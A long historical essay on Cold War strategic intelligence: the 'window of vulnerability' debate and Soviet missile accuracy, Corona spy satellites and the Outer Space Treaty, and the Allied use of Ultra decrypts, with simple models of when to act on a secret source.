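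A Soviet strike that destroyed the American ICBM silos would still leave the United States with its bombers and submarines. People who worried about a "window of vulnerability" replied that only the ICBMs could strike the Soviet missiles remaining in their silos. An American president could destroy Soviet cities, they argued, but the Soviet Union would then use those missiles to destroy American cities. A president who knew this might give way in a crisis before either side fired a shot. Those who held this view expected the danger to last from the early 1980s until the mid or late 1980s, when the United States would have new missiles. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, spoke of five to seven perilous years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Soviet Vulnerabilities*.

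The claim depended heavily on how accurate Soviet missiles were. The chance that one warhead destroys a silo is

1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

where R is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo, and C is the typical miss distance. Half of all warheads land within a distance C of the target. If R and C are equal, the warhead has a 50 percent chance of destroying the silo.

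Suppose R is 300 meters and C is 250. R/C is then 1.2, and its square is 1.44. Since 0.5 to the power of 1.44 is about 0.369, the silo has a 36.9 percent chance of surviving one warhead. Its chance of surviving two is 0.369 squared, or about 13.6 percent, so an attack with two warheads on each of 1,000 silos would leave about 136. If C is 400 meters, the chance of surviving one warhead rises to 67.7 percent, and about 459 silos survive the attack, more than three times as many.

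A more powerful warhead can make up for poor accuracy, but the increase in power has to be large. The lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive power, so halving the miss distance helps as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful.

American intelligence estimated that the Soviet missiles that appeared in the late 1970s would typically miss their targets by 220 to 280 meters. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, found in Soviet records that the typical miss was 350 to 430 meters. The table applies the formula to both ranges, again with a lethal radius of 300 meters and two warheads per silo. The last column uses Podvig's assumption that 85 percent of the missiles work.

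| Miss distance | Source of the figure | Silos left if every missile works | Silos left if 85 percent work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 meters | American estimate, low end | 76 | 148 |
| 280 meters | American estimate, high end | 204 | 285 |
| 350 meters | Soviet records, low end | 361 | 437 |
| 430 meters | Soviet records, high end | 509 | 572 |

The first row comes close to the claim that the Soviet Union could destroy 90 percent of the silos. With the Soviet figures, between a third and a little more than half of the silos survive. These numbers are rough because real warheads varied in power. Podvig did a fuller calculation with the actual warheads and the number of missiles in service each year. He found that in 1991 the Soviet Union barely reached the capability that American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier. It did not deploy missiles with a typical miss distance of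 220 meters until 1988.

Most of Podvig's data come from the papers of one Soviet official, Vitalii Kataev. But in 1985 American intelligence also concluded that one of the main Soviet missiles was less accurate than it had thought, and raised its estimate of the typical miss from about 220 meters to about 390. The Soviet tests also covered only 6,300 kilometers, while missiles aimed at American silos would have had to fly 8,000 to 9,000, so they might have been less accurate in a war.

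### Team B and the Scowcroft Commission

When the Soviet Union first deployed missiles with separately aimed warheads, in 1974, American agencies put their typical miss distance at about 470 meters at best. They expected the next generation, due in the early 1980s, to reach 280 meters. In 1976 the government set up a panel called Team B to assess the same intelligence separately. The panel challenged the agencies' view of Soviet accuracy, and the agencies resisted at first but then generally adopted a figure of about 400 meters. The true figure for the missiles deployed in 1974 was 650 to 700 meters, so even the original estimate had overstated their accuracy.

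This change was small, but a second mistake made it much more important. In October 1977 the Soviet Union began testing new versions of its missiles, with improvements mainly to the guidance system and the part that releases the warheads. American analysts apparently mistook them for the next generation, arriving several years early, and assumed they had the accuracy the analysts had expected of that generation.

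Team B also made claims about Soviet intentions, and Podvig finds that it influenced later official estimates. One of these said the Soviet goal was to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". Podvig thinks the Soviet program was mainly meant to let missiles survive an attack and strike back. The Soviet Union spent heavily on mobile missiles and on electronics that could withstand radiation. In 1980 it shelved a guided warhead that would have made its missiles much more accurate, a decision that would be hard to explain if the government had been preparing a first strike.

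American intelligence also overestimated how well Soviet missiles were protected. It thought that about 650 of them could survive an American first strike, while Podvig puts the number at about 300 in 1979. About 40 percent of Soviet silos could withstand no more than a tenth of the pressure that the best ones could. The United States therefore overestimated the danger to its own silos and underestimated the danger to Soviet ones.

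In 1983 the Scowcroft Commission, a presidential commission, reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. It recommended putting the MX, a new American missile, in the same Minuteman silos that were supposed to be vulnerable. Its conclusion did not depend on American intelligence's lower estimate of Soviet missile accuracy, which came two years later. Even in 1980, official analysts had judged that American bombers and submarines alone could destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy. A real loss of silos need not have created a window, as in Van Evera's example of two armies whose strength changes without either being able to conquer the other.

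The people who raised the alarm still got much of what they wanted. The United States developed the MX and a more accurate submarine missile, and began a missile defense program. Critics of SALT II, the 1979 treaty limiting both countries' long-range weapons, also gained a new argument against it. But *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) gives less weight to rivalry among government departments than to a conservative turn in American politics, new technology for defense and command, and a growing sense of insecurity. Most of those who warned of the window probably believed it was real.

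### Planning for the worst case

The people who raised these alarms had to decide before they knew the truth. A new missile takes years to build, so a government that waits for proof of a gap may be unable to close it in time. The Soviet Union hid its forces and sometimes exaggerated them, and Bird and Bird call the missile estimates wrong but reasonable. Before 1949, most American forecasters had made the opposite mistake, predicting that the first Soviet bomb would come years later than it did. If underestimating an enemy could mean losing a war, while overestimating it only wasted money, planners had good reason to lean toward higher estimates.

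Hindsight makes these mistakes look more obvious than they were. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) describes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's study of the warnings before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. She found that signals which later seemed unmistakable had been hard to pick out from a mass of irrelevant information. The evidence against the missile gap, such as the working group's April 1960 report, was also hard to pick out.

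This is a good argument for taking precautions, but it does not justify treating the worst case as the likely one. The analysts of 1956 said plainly that they were unsure of their bomber forecast. But according to an official estimate in 1981, a well-executed Soviet attack could already destroy 75 to 80 percent of the Minuteman silos, and a reader could not easily tell that this figure depended on a guess about how accurate Soviet missiles were.

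The better precautions, such as spy planes and satellites, were useful whether the Soviet Union had ten missiles or five hundred. So were measures that made American forces harder to destroy, which Albert Wohlstetter, Roberta's husband and a leading nuclear strategist, spent much of his career promoting. He also distrusted forecasts that came with a demand for drastic action, and in 1963 he advised skepticism whenever "sweeping predictions on any subject come tied to a prescription".

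Building more accurate American missiles as insurance was riskier, because Soviet planners also had to consider the worst case. In interviews published by the National Security Archive in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, former Soviet officials recalled studying satellite photographs of American missile fields. The silos stood close together and looked poorly protected. Because the missiles did not seem built to survive an attack, the Soviet high command concluded that the United States must intend to fire them first.

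## The early leads in space, 1957 to 1967

In the decade after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the Soviet Union and the United States each had a lead in space. The Soviet Union had more powerful rockets and achieved most of the famous firsts, while the United States was ahead in photographing the other side's territory from orbit. The Soviet government once condemned satellite photography as a violation of sovereignty, but it later followed the United States in using it, and Soviet planners studied satellite photographs of American missile fields.

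### Soviet rockets and Khrushchev's claims

Sputnik weighed 83.6 kilograms, according to NASA. A month later Sputnik II carried a payload of 508 kilograms, including a dog. The first American satellite reached orbit only at the end of January 1958. In August 1960 the Soviet Union brought a 10,000-pound spacecraft full of animals back to Earth within seven miles of its target, according to Stephen Buono's *The Province of All Mankind* (2025). In April 1961 the Soviet Union put Yuri Gagarin into orbit.

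The Soviet Union had combined its satellite program with its missile program, while the United States kept the two apart so that satellites would not delay missiles. Six days after Sputnik's launch, Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles told the National Security Council (1957) that launching first had never been a major American objective. Another official asked whether the country had plans to win the next race, perhaps to a manned satellite or the moon. President Eisenhower answered that the United States could not try to outdo the Soviets in every field and that it needed, above all, a military posture they would respect.

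The Soviet missile that carried Sputnik was better suited to space than to war. It gave Khrushchev a lead in lifting heavy loads, which he used to make people believe that he also led in missiles ready to fire, though he did not. After the cosmonauts Yuri Gagarin and Gherman Titov had flown, he said the Soviet Union could replace them "with other loads that can be directed to any place on earth".

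Khrushchev gained a good deal of prestige from Sputnik. Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, told the National Security Council that Soviet propaganda was presenting the satellite as proof of the communist system, apparently with poorer countries in mind. America's allies mostly stayed firm, but even the best of them wanted assurance that the Soviets had not overtaken the United States.

Khrushchev's claims also frightened Americans. According to NASA, Senator Richard Russell, chair of the Armed Services Committee, said after Sputnik that the Russians had "the ultimate weapon". Fear of a missile gap added to the pressure for an American buildup, so Khrushchev's use of his temporary lead in space encouraged the United States to widen its own lead in missiles. Buono thinks Soviet leaders slowly came to see that secrecy was hurting them, because Americans so often overestimated Soviet strength.

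### Permission to pass overhead

In 1957 nobody had settled whether a satellite, like an aircraft, needed permission to cross another country. This mattered to American officials, who wanted to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit. Two years earlier, the National Security Council's *NSC 5520* had recorded a scientific panel's advice to launch a very small satellite and re-examine the law on "Freedom of Space". According to The Space Review, the historians Walter McDougall and Stephen Ambrose used this document in the 1980s to argue that the civilian satellite program was meant to establish a right of overflight. In their account, an innocuous scientific satellite would pass over every country without objection, and spy satellites could then do the same.

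Historians still debate how much this aim influenced the decision of 1955, but by 1957 Quarles was describing it to the council as one of the program's objectives. He reported that Sputnik had crossed nearly every country without a protest. Two days earlier he had told Eisenhower that the Russians had unintentionally done the United States "a good turn", and Eisenhower had asked about a reconnaissance satellite.

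Loftus Becker, the State Department's legal adviser, later argued against rushing into a space treaty, since governments were already accepting overflight by saying nothing. But the precedent was narrow, because a government that had let a scientific satellite pass had not agreed to let other countries photograph its territory from orbit. After Sputnik, the Soviet Union could hardly object to satellites flying overhead, so it objected to their use for spying, which it insisted was illegal whether the camera was in a balloon, an aircraft or a satellite.

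### How Corona worked

The U-2 flew too high for Soviet fighters to reach, but when its flights over the Soviet Union began in 1956, American officials expected to continue them for only a year or two. Soviet radar tracked the first flight, and each new one risked a protest. The air force was developing reconnaissance satellites, but the work was behind schedule and newspapers had begun to write about it.

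On February 7, 1958, Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, and Edwin Land, who had helped plan the U-2, proposed a smaller satellite project to the president. The Eisenhower Library's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* (1958) records the meeting. The satellite would circle the earth a few times and drop its film in a capsule. Land said an aircraft's camera could make out an object four feet across, but the satellite's could only make out objects at least 50 to 100 feet across. He suggested using it for "scouting", to show where to point better cameras.

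Eisenhower approved the project, which became Corona. To hide it, the government publicly canceled the film-return part of the air force program and secretly restarted it under the CIA and the air force. According to a history in a collection published by the CIA (1995), contractors were furious, and some of them later learned that the project had continued. The government could not hide the launches, so it announced a series of scientific flights called Discoverer, some of which would carry mice.

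A Thor missile with a second stage on top took off southward from the California coast, so that debris from a failure would fall into the ocean. It put the satellite into an orbit that passed near both poles. Because the earth turned beneath this orbit, the satellite crossed a different strip of land each time around. It kept a steady orientation relative to the ground while its camera swept from side to side. As it passed over Alaska on its last orbit, it began the sequence that released the film capsule. The capsule came down near Hawaii, where an aircraft caught it in midair. Killian and Land had doubted that the technology of the time could scan film in orbit and radio back enough detail.

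Twelve missions failed, and a thirteenth returned safely but carried no film. Richard Bissell, who ran the program for the CIA, called it "a most heartbreaking business". Engineers could examine a damaged aircraft, but when a satellite was lost they had only its radio signals and had to guess what had gone wrong. They learned that a guess was wrong when the next satellite failed.

The first fully successful CORONA satellite was launched on August 18, 1960. Its film was recovered the next day, 110 days after the Soviet Union shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2 and ended the overflights. *CORONA*, published by the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, says the mission photographed 1.65 million square miles of Soviet territory, nearly a fifth of the country. The CIA collection also gives a lower figure, one million square miles including parts of Eastern Europe,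 but says the mission covered more of the Soviet Union than all the earlier U-2 flights together. The table compares CORONA with the U-2, using a count of U-2 flights from the National Security Archive (2002).

| | U-2 over the Soviet Union | Corona |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1956 to 1960 | 1960 to 1972 |
| Flights | 23 successful, then one shot down | 145 missions, many of the early ones failures |
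| Finest detail | About 2 to 4 feet | About 40 feet at first, 10 feet by 1963, 5 to 7 feet at the end |
| Main limit | Soviet protests and air defenses | Equipment failures and coarser pictures |

Corona's wide coverage was more useful for counting missiles than the U-2's sharper pictures, because analysts had to rule out hidden bases. Corona eventually photographed every Soviet launch complex for medium-range and longer-range missiles, and its pictures helped end the missile gap scare. It also found Soviet air defenses, which allowed American planners to choose bomber routes. The Soviet Union had reason to fear in 1946 that foreign inspectors would give the United States a list of targets, and by the early 1960s the United States was compiling such a list from satellite photographs.

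The CIA and the air force planned Corona as a stopgap until better satellites were ready. They ordered only a dozen rockets for it at first, but used it for almost twelve years.

### The ban on bombs in orbit

Some American officers wanted to put nuclear weapons in orbit too. A bomb there might reach its target within minutes of an order and be harder to destroy than an airfield. The strategist Thomas Schelling thought critics had not considered such weapons on their merits, since they might make a surprise attack less tempting. But orbital weapons would cost more and be less accurate than missiles on the ground.

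In 1962 Canada proposed banning orbital weapons without waiting for wider disarmament. An American committee opposed the proposal because it lacked inspections. President Kennedy asked whether each country could instead declare that it would not put such weapons in orbit and monitor the other with its own equipment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that this would set a bad precedent and give the Soviets a "free period" to develop an orbital weapon in secret. The CIA worried that the Soviets would also demand a ban on spy satellites. Kennedy overruled these objections in October, but Soviet diplomats replied that the United States would first have to give up its bases in Europe and Asia.

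Both governments also had evidence of what nuclear weapons could do in space. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 248 miles above the Pacific. The earth's magnetic field trapped electrons from the blast, and these endangered every country's satellites and astronauts. Kennedy had promised to send Americans to the moon, and he worried that more tests could make the journey impossible. The Cuban missile crisis made both sides more willing to negotiate, and in August 1963 they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in space, in the atmosphere and under water.

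By that summer the Soviet Union had also dropped its objection to spy satellites. Its own were becoming useful. In September Gromyko, by then foreign minister, announced that his government was ready to ban nuclear weapons from space. On October 17 the UN General Assembly adopted *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963) without a vote. The resolution welcomed American and Soviet statements that they did not intend to station nuclear weapons in space, and it called on all other countries to refrain as well. It was not binding and provided for no inspectors. Buono regards the unspoken Soviet acceptance of spy satellites as the biggest American gain from these negotiations.

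### What the Outer Space Treaty covers

In early 1966 a Soviet spacecraft made the first soft landing on the moon, and an American one followed within months. American officials wanted a binding rule against territorial claims before people landed there, and in May President Johnson proposed a treaty. Buono reports that the American and Soviet drafts already shared about 80 percent of their content, much of it copied from earlier agreements on space and Antarctica.

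The remaining disputes were about access. The Americans wanted a right to inspect moon bases at any time. The Soviets wanted any country that let one treaty member build a satellite-tracking station to let all the others do the same. The Soviets dropped this demand, and the Americans accepted visits to moon bases "on a basis of reciprocity" and with advance notice. The treaty opened for signature on January 27, 1967, and took effect that October.

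Article IV of the treaty bars countries from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, installing them on the moon or other celestial bodies, or stationing them in space in any other way. It also forbids military bases, maneuvers and weapons tests on the moon and other celestial bodies.

These last prohibitions do not apply to the space around the earth. Countries may put conventional weapons in orbit, build anti-satellite weapons, and spy from space. The Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes that the treaty also permits nuclear missiles that pass through space on the way to a target.

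The Soviet Union tested the limits of Article IV two days before the treaty was signed, when it successfully launched a missile designed to enter orbit and come down before completing one circuit. Such a missile could approach the United States from the south, where there were no warning radars. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said it did not violate the treaty because it never made a full orbit, although some American officials disagreed. A stronger argument that the tests were legal was that the missiles carried no nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union stopped the tests in 1971, but a Russian military report of 1991 suggests that the treaty had little to do with it. The weapon was meant to get around missile defenses, and the United States had no effective ones.

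McDougall called the Outer Space Treaty "all show and no substance" as a way to keep weapons out of space. The historian Hal Brands credits it with making more ambitious arms agreements possible later. McDougall is probably right about the treaty's immediate effect, because bombs in orbit were a poor investment with or without it. But the Joint Chiefs had expected orbital bombs to become competitive with missiles, and a ban is easier to adopt before anyone has built the weapon. Buono finds that no country has broken the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit.

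### Satellites and the treaties of 1972

In May 1972, the month of the last Corona mission, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defenses. Each side would check the other's compliance by "national technical means", which included spy satellites, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The treaty also barred each country from interfering with the other's means of verification or deliberately concealing things to defeat them, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks.

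The United States had now turned its lead in observation into a rule that protected observation by both sides. The treaty gave it a right to use satellites that it did not publicly admit to having until President Carter acknowledged them in 1978. That right ended when the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, but the satellites remained in use.

### Why agreement was possible when it had failed in 1946

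The Baruch Plan would have required the United States to give up bombs it already had and the Soviet Union to abandon its bomb project. The space agreements of 1963 and 1967 did not require either country to give up a weapon it relied on, and both kept their missiles, bombers and submarines.

Verification was also easier. The 1946 plan needed inspectors inside Soviet factories, which Stalin would not accept. Once satellites could watch from overhead, the Soviet Union could protect much less by refusing inspectors. Cyrus Vance, a senior American official, admitted to the Senate that the Soviets might orbit a few nuclear weapons unnoticed, but he argued that so few would not be a serious threat. In 1946 the Joint Chiefs had warned that even inspections 99 percent effective would guarantee nothing. At that time no other country had the bomb, so a few hidden ones could have changed the balance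 of power. By 1967 both countries had so many nuclear weapons that a few more in orbit would have mattered little.

The Soviet Union accepted observation from space only after it had begun to catch up. This differs from Ikenberry's theory, in which weaker states are most willing to accept a leader's rules when the gap in power is widest. While only the United States had working spy satellites, the Soviet Union had every reason to call them illegal. Once it had its own, a ban would have hurt it too. The United States still gained more from satellites, because it had few other ways to see inside the Soviet Union, but both governments now had a reason to leave each other's satellites alone.

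Many space lawyers in these years thought the failure to control the bomb showed that rules should be made before the technology arrived. The ban on orbital weapons followed that advice, but it was also much easier to agree on than control of the bomb. The Soviet Union had been working on its partial-orbit missile since the early 1960s and kept testing it for four years after signing the treaty.

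## Ultra and the problem of using a secret advantage without revealing it

The Soviet Union knew that American satellites were photographing it but could do little to stop them. A broken cipher is a more fragile advantage, because an enemy who learns of the break can change the cipher. In the Second World War, Britain and later the United States read a large share of Germany's secret radio messages. Each time their commanders acted on one, they risked revealing that they had broken the ciphers.

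### Enigma and Ultra

German forces enciphered most of these messages on Enigma, a machine whose turning rotors replaced each letter with another. The recipient needed the same machine with the same settings, such as the choice of rotors, their order, and their starting positions. Naval operators chose three rotors from a set of eight, which gave 336 arrangements (8 × 7 × 6), not counting the other settings. Most settings changed daily.

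Polish mathematicians had worked out the wiring of the army and air force Enigma rotors before the war, and the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park built on their work. The usual method, as Oehlen (2025) describes it in *Enigma*, was to guess a few words of a message. This was often easy because weather stations began their reports the same way each time. Electromechanical machines then ruled out settings that could not have turned those words into the intercepted letters. The codebreakers had to start again every day for each network, and the German navy alone had thirteen ciphers for different kinds of radio traffic.

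*Ultra* was the British code name for intelligence from the more important enemy ciphers. The staff at Bletchley Park grew from about 120 in 1939 to nearly 7,000 by early 1944, according to History Today's *The Enigma of Ultra*. They were reading German air force messages regularly from the spring of 1940, but the messages made little difference for a year. Hinsley (1992), a historian who had worked at Bletchley, explains in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* that during the fighting in Norway and France, Britain had no secure procedures for getting decrypts to the people who needed them.

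### Rules for acting on a decrypt

The British solved this problem partly by limiting who knew about Ultra. Special liaison units, small teams attached to the main headquarters abroad, received Ultra over their own radio links. They showed it to the commander and a few named officers, then took the papers back.

The US Navy let fewer people know about Ultra than the British did. Kenneth Knowles, who tracked U-boats (German submarines) for the US fleet's commander, recalled in *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, 1977) that only three people at his headquarters handled Ultra. Perhaps half a dozen senior officers knew it existed, and the commanders at sea did not. The British tracking room, by contrast, discussed Ultra with naval commands ashore by scrambled telephone.

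Other rules covered what commanders could do with Ultra. An Admiralty directive quoted by Oehlen said that no operation should jeopardize the source by making the enemy suspicious. An attack therefore needed another plausible explanation. In the Mediterranean, the British would send a reconnaissance aircraft over a convoy they had already found through decrypts, and make sure its crews saw the plane before the attack. Bletchley sometimes told the Admiralty to credit air reconnaissance in statements to the press. The British also spread a rumor that they had a new radar able to detect U-boats at very long range.

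Under these rules, the British might have to let a convoy pass if no aircraft could reach it in time. Oehlen quotes Ralph Bennett, another Bletchley veteran, who wondered why the Allies had not sunk more enemy tankers in the Mediterranean and thought security was the most likely reason. Nobody seems to have kept a systematic record of the chances that commanders passed up.

### Crete and the Mediterranean convoys

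In May 1941 Bletchley decrypted full details of the German plan to attack Crete, early enough for the British and their allies to prepare. They were still too weak to hold the island, though Hinsley thinks the warning made the German success a Pyrrhic victory. A month or two earlier, Ultra had given similar warning of the attack on Greece, but no force that Britain could spare would have stopped it.

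Ultra was more useful against the ships that supplied General Erwin Rommel's army in North Africa. At the end of June 1941, Bletchley broke an Italian machine cipher used for messages about this shipping. It read 600 of these messages in July 1941 and 4,000 in July 1942. Around the time of a British offensive in November 1941, the share of supply ships that the British sank rose from 20 to 50 percent. By the end of the year, the British had driven Rommel back.

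The Germans did not work out how the British were finding the ships, but they responded to the losses by sending more aircraft to the Mediterranean and suppressing the British base on Malta. Britain could still find out where the convoys were going but had much less to attack them with. A secret advantage can therefore lose its value even while it stays secret. The Germans also moved 21 U-boats, a third of their operational fleet, from the Atlantic to the Mediterranean, which gave Allied ships in the Atlantic some relief.

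From January to June 1942 the advantage partly reversed, because the Germans were reading the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo. Bletchley then recovered the German army's ciphers, and in July the British stopped Rommel at El Alamein in Egypt. Their commander, General Auchinleck, said that without Ultra, Rommel would have reached Cairo. By the larger battle there in October, the British had about five times as many tanks and aircraft as Rommel, and Hinsley considers that superiority in numbers more important than Ultra.

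### The Atlantic and the blackout of 1942

Bletchley could not read the German navy's main cipher until the British captured the submarine U-110, with its Enigma machine and instructions, in May 1941. The Admiralty then used decrypts mainly to steer convoys around waiting U-boats. U-boats sank an average of 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June, and 120,000 tons a month for the rest of the year. Hinsley cites a calculation that the Allies saved about 350 ships in this period.

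At the end of January 1942 the Atlantic U-boats moved to their own cipher, Triton, and that year their Enigma machines also gained a fourth rotor. Bletchley could not read Triton until December. Germany seems to have made the change mainly because U-boat traffic was growing and it wanted fewer messages on the same settings, not because it had found out about Ultra. The blackout did little harm at first, since the U-boats were hunting alone off the American coast and needed few radio orders. The harm became clear when they returned to the convoy routes in groups. The table uses figures from the German historian Jürgen Rohwer.

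| Period | How well the Allies could read U-boat messages | Convoys the U-boats found |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 1941 | With almost no delay | 4 percent |
| September to December 1941 | With short delays | 18 percent |
| July to December 1942 | Not until December | 34 percent |
| January 1943 | Often with no delay | 20 percent |

Only slightly more U-boats were on the route in late 1942 than in late 1941, so their number does not explain the rise to 34 percent. By January 1943 the average number of boats had risen from 24 to 40, yet they found a smaller share of the convoys. But the table probably overstates Ultra's effect, because the Germans were getting better at reading Allied signals over the same period.

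The German navy's codebreakers, the B-Dienst, were reading many of the radio orders that told Allied convoys where to go. On February 18, 1943, they found the position of a westbound convoy, ON.166, and the U-boat command set up a long patrol line to catch it. The next day Bletchley read the German order, and the Allies turned the convoy south. That same day the B-Dienst read a position report that gave away the turn, and the Germans ordered four more boats to extend the line. Bletchley read this order on February 20, too late. The U-boats sank 15 ships over the next six days, and the Germans lost two boats.

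Another German change in early March left Bletchley unable to read U-boat messages for about ten days. In the first twenty days of that month, U-boats sank 40 of the 202 ships in four eastbound convoys. Bletchley recovered the cipher, but by then there were so many U-boats that a convoy could hardly avoid them all. The Allies won that spring by attacking the U-boats around the convoys with more escorts, better radar and long-range aircraft. Ultra helped them choose where to send the ships and planes. In May the U-boats withdrew from the North Atlantic.

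Allied officials began to suspect that the losses that month had something to do with their own ciphers. They had first feared a leak in February but established it only in May, according to *Compromise of Naval Ciphers #3 and #5*, a US Navy history. They could read German messages that referred to what the B-Dienst had found, an advantage the Germans lacked, but they did not change the convoy cipher until June.

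### Coventry

*Oh what a tangled web we weave…* (GCER, 2013) reports that 515 German bombers attacked the English city of Coventry on November 14, 1940, and destroyed a third of its buildings, while the defenders shot down only one bomber. According to a popular story, Prime Minister Winston Churchill knew from Ultra that Coventry was the target and let it burn to protect the source.

This story is almost certainly false. British intelligence knew that a large raid was coming, but Churchill seems to have expected it to hit London. Hinsley finds no substance in any claim that Ultra was valuable during the Blitz, the German bombing campaign of 1940 and 1941. The political scientist Robert Axelrod's *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979) notes that the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn both rejected the story soon after it appeared in print. The story also exaggerates how hard the choice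 would have been. Britain was learning about German air operations from prisoners, captured equipment and low-level radio traffic, so it could have warned Coventry without Ultra being the only possible explanation.

### Why German inquiries cleared Enigma

The Germans had good evidence from the start of the war that Enigma was insecure. In late 1939, after conquering Poland, they found decrypted German messages among Polish papers. *Der Fall WICHER*, Meyer's study for the US National Security Agency, traces their response. They questioned captured Poles, who could tell them that Poland had read Enigma but not how. German experts found a weakness in the way operators told each other their message settings, corrected it in 1940, and concluded that the problem was solved.

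In August 1943 German intelligence passed on a report from an agent in Washington that the Americans were reading orders to U-boats. That month, the German navy noticed that Allied forces had appeared at all its meeting points at sea between August 3 and 11. The Allies had been careless, since their rules should have kept them from visiting so many. The navy considered whether someone had broken Enigma, but preferred to blame radar and treason.

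The investigators were mostly looking for a traitor or a stolen list of settings, and they chose remedies to match, such as adding a secret word known only to one officer on each U-boat. These measures made Bletchley's work harder but did not stop it. German experts knew in principle that someone could attack Enigma with enough machinery, but did not believe the Allies had built it. A prisoner in North Africa told them that the British and Americans had a very large joint "park" of punch-card machines, but nobody followed this up. Meyer thinks it was a garbled reference to Bletchley Park.

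The organization of German intelligence also helped the Allies. The army's codebreakers held the Polish papers and would not show them to their rivals in the armed forces high command. The navy apparently never learned of the Polish success. Some of the people judging Enigma's security had also helped design it. Officials held that Enigma was safe, so they kept putting off improvements that might have ended Ultra, including a new type of rotor that was ready for production in February 1943.

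After a few months of work in 1944, a young German naval lieutenant named Frowein showed that a codebreaker who could guess 50 letters of an Enigma message could find the machine's settings. The navy decorated him and ordered new rotors, but too late to make a difference.

Meyer concludes that the Allies were wrong to assume that any German knowledge of their success would end it. The Germans had such knowledge for five and a half years, and Ultra survived. Its survival does not prove that the security rules worked, since German mistakes may have saved it anyway, though the cover stories probably did encourage the German navy to credit radar. But the Allies could not have known how much the Germans would overlook. Unlike General Groves with the atomic monopoly, Bletchley's codebreakers had reason to fear losing Ultra every time the Germans changed a procedure, but they kept most of it until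 the end of the war.

### When to spend a secret

Axelrod asked when a government should use a secret source if it might lose the source by doing so. The same problem arises with double agents, spies and new weapons. The government knows how much is at stake today but not how much will be at stake later. If it uses the secret at every opportunity, it may have nothing left for the most important battle, but if it waits for that battle, it gives up many smaller gains and may never use the secret at all.

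Axelrod showed that, in his model, the holder of a secret does best to use it whenever the stakes are above a certain threshold and otherwise wait. He illustrated this with a game in which a player pays to keep rolling a die until satisfied. On average, a player who stops at the first roll gains $7, one who waits for a three or better gains $8.25, and one who holds out for a six loses $3.

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) later gave a general equation for a secret that can survive being used. As a simple case, suppose the stake in each period, s, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a gain in the next period is worth 95 percent of the same gain now. Each use leaves the secret intact with probability q, and an unused secret always survives. Let V be the value of the secret at the start of a period, before the holder learns the stake.

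Using the secret is worth s + 0.95qV, which is the gain now plus the chance of still having the secret next period. Waiting is worth 0.95V. The threshold T is the stake at which the two are equal:

T = 0.95(1 − q)V

The stake is above T with probability 1 − T, and its average is then (1 + T)/2. Otherwise the holder waits. So

V = (1 − T)[(1 + T)/2 + 0.95qV] + T(0.95V)

Collecting the terms in V and using the first equation to simplify gives

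V(1 − 0.95q) = (1 + T²)/2

Replacing V with T/[0.95(1 − q)] leaves an equation in T alone:

T² − 2kT + 1 = 0, where k = (1 − 0.95q)/[0.95(1 − q)]

The solution between 0 and 1 is T = k − √(k² − 1). If q is 0.5, k is about 1.105, T is about 0.63 and V is about 1.3. If cover stories raise q to 0.95, k is about 2.053, T falls to about 0.26 and V rises to about 5.5.

| Chance the secret survives a use | Act on stakes above | Share of periods in which to act | Value with the best threshold | Value if used every time |
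|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 37 percent | 1.34 | 0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.49 | 51 percent | 2.59 | 2.08 |
| 0.95 | 0.26 | 74 percent | 5.48 | 5.13 |

Without good cover, patience raises the secret's value from 0.95 to 1.34, while good cover raises it to 5.13 even without patience. In this example, disguising the source adds far more value than holding back, and a holder with good disguises should act on most of what it learns. The Coventry story gives the opposite impression, that the way to protect a secret is to hold back.

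A secret can be lost even when its holder doesn't use it, as the blackout of 1942 showed. Suppose there is also a one in ten chance each period that the enemy changes its cipher for unrelated reasons. With q at 0.5, the threshold falls from 0.63 to about 0.45, because the holder may lose the secret before the occasion it was being saved for.

The Battle of the Atlantic offers a rough test of whether the Allies limited their use of Ultra to protect the secret. Rerouting a convoy revealed little, because the Germans did not know how many ships were at sea or where they should have been. The sudden loss of a U-boat was more suspicious, because they knew exactly where they had sent it. If the Allies were protecting the secret, we would expect them to have used Ultra more freely to save ships than to sink U-boats. Oehlen matched 43,272 decrypts with the records of 676 U-boats from December 1942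 onward. In the days after the Allies decrypted a U-boat's position, it sank about 80 percent fewer ships than at other times, but its chance of surviving fell by only about one percentage point.

Oehlen attributes part of this difference to restraint. The comparison alone cannot show how much, because a U-boat is harder to find and sink than a convoy is to redirect. But two other patterns fit the theory. The Allies attacked more readily late in the war, when they had less future use of the secret to protect, and American forces attacked more readily than the British, who depended more on Atlantic supplies.

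The calculation treats q as fixed, but an enemy's suspicion depends on what has already happened. *Intelligence Breakthroughs* (Bils, Judd and Smith, 2024) models an enemy that does not know whether anyone is listening. Each quiet period makes the enemy less suspicious and more open in its messages, so a listener has reason to hold back early and strike later. The paper quotes the tennis player Andre Agassi, who could read an opponent's serve but ignored what he knew for most of a match to avoid revealing it.

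A comment from the University of Kent also objected that the 2014 version requires users to guess probabilities and put numbers on stakes that nobody can measure. No commander in 1942 could have said whether q was 0.8 or 0.95. The model is better for seeing which way a change should push a decision than for making the decision.

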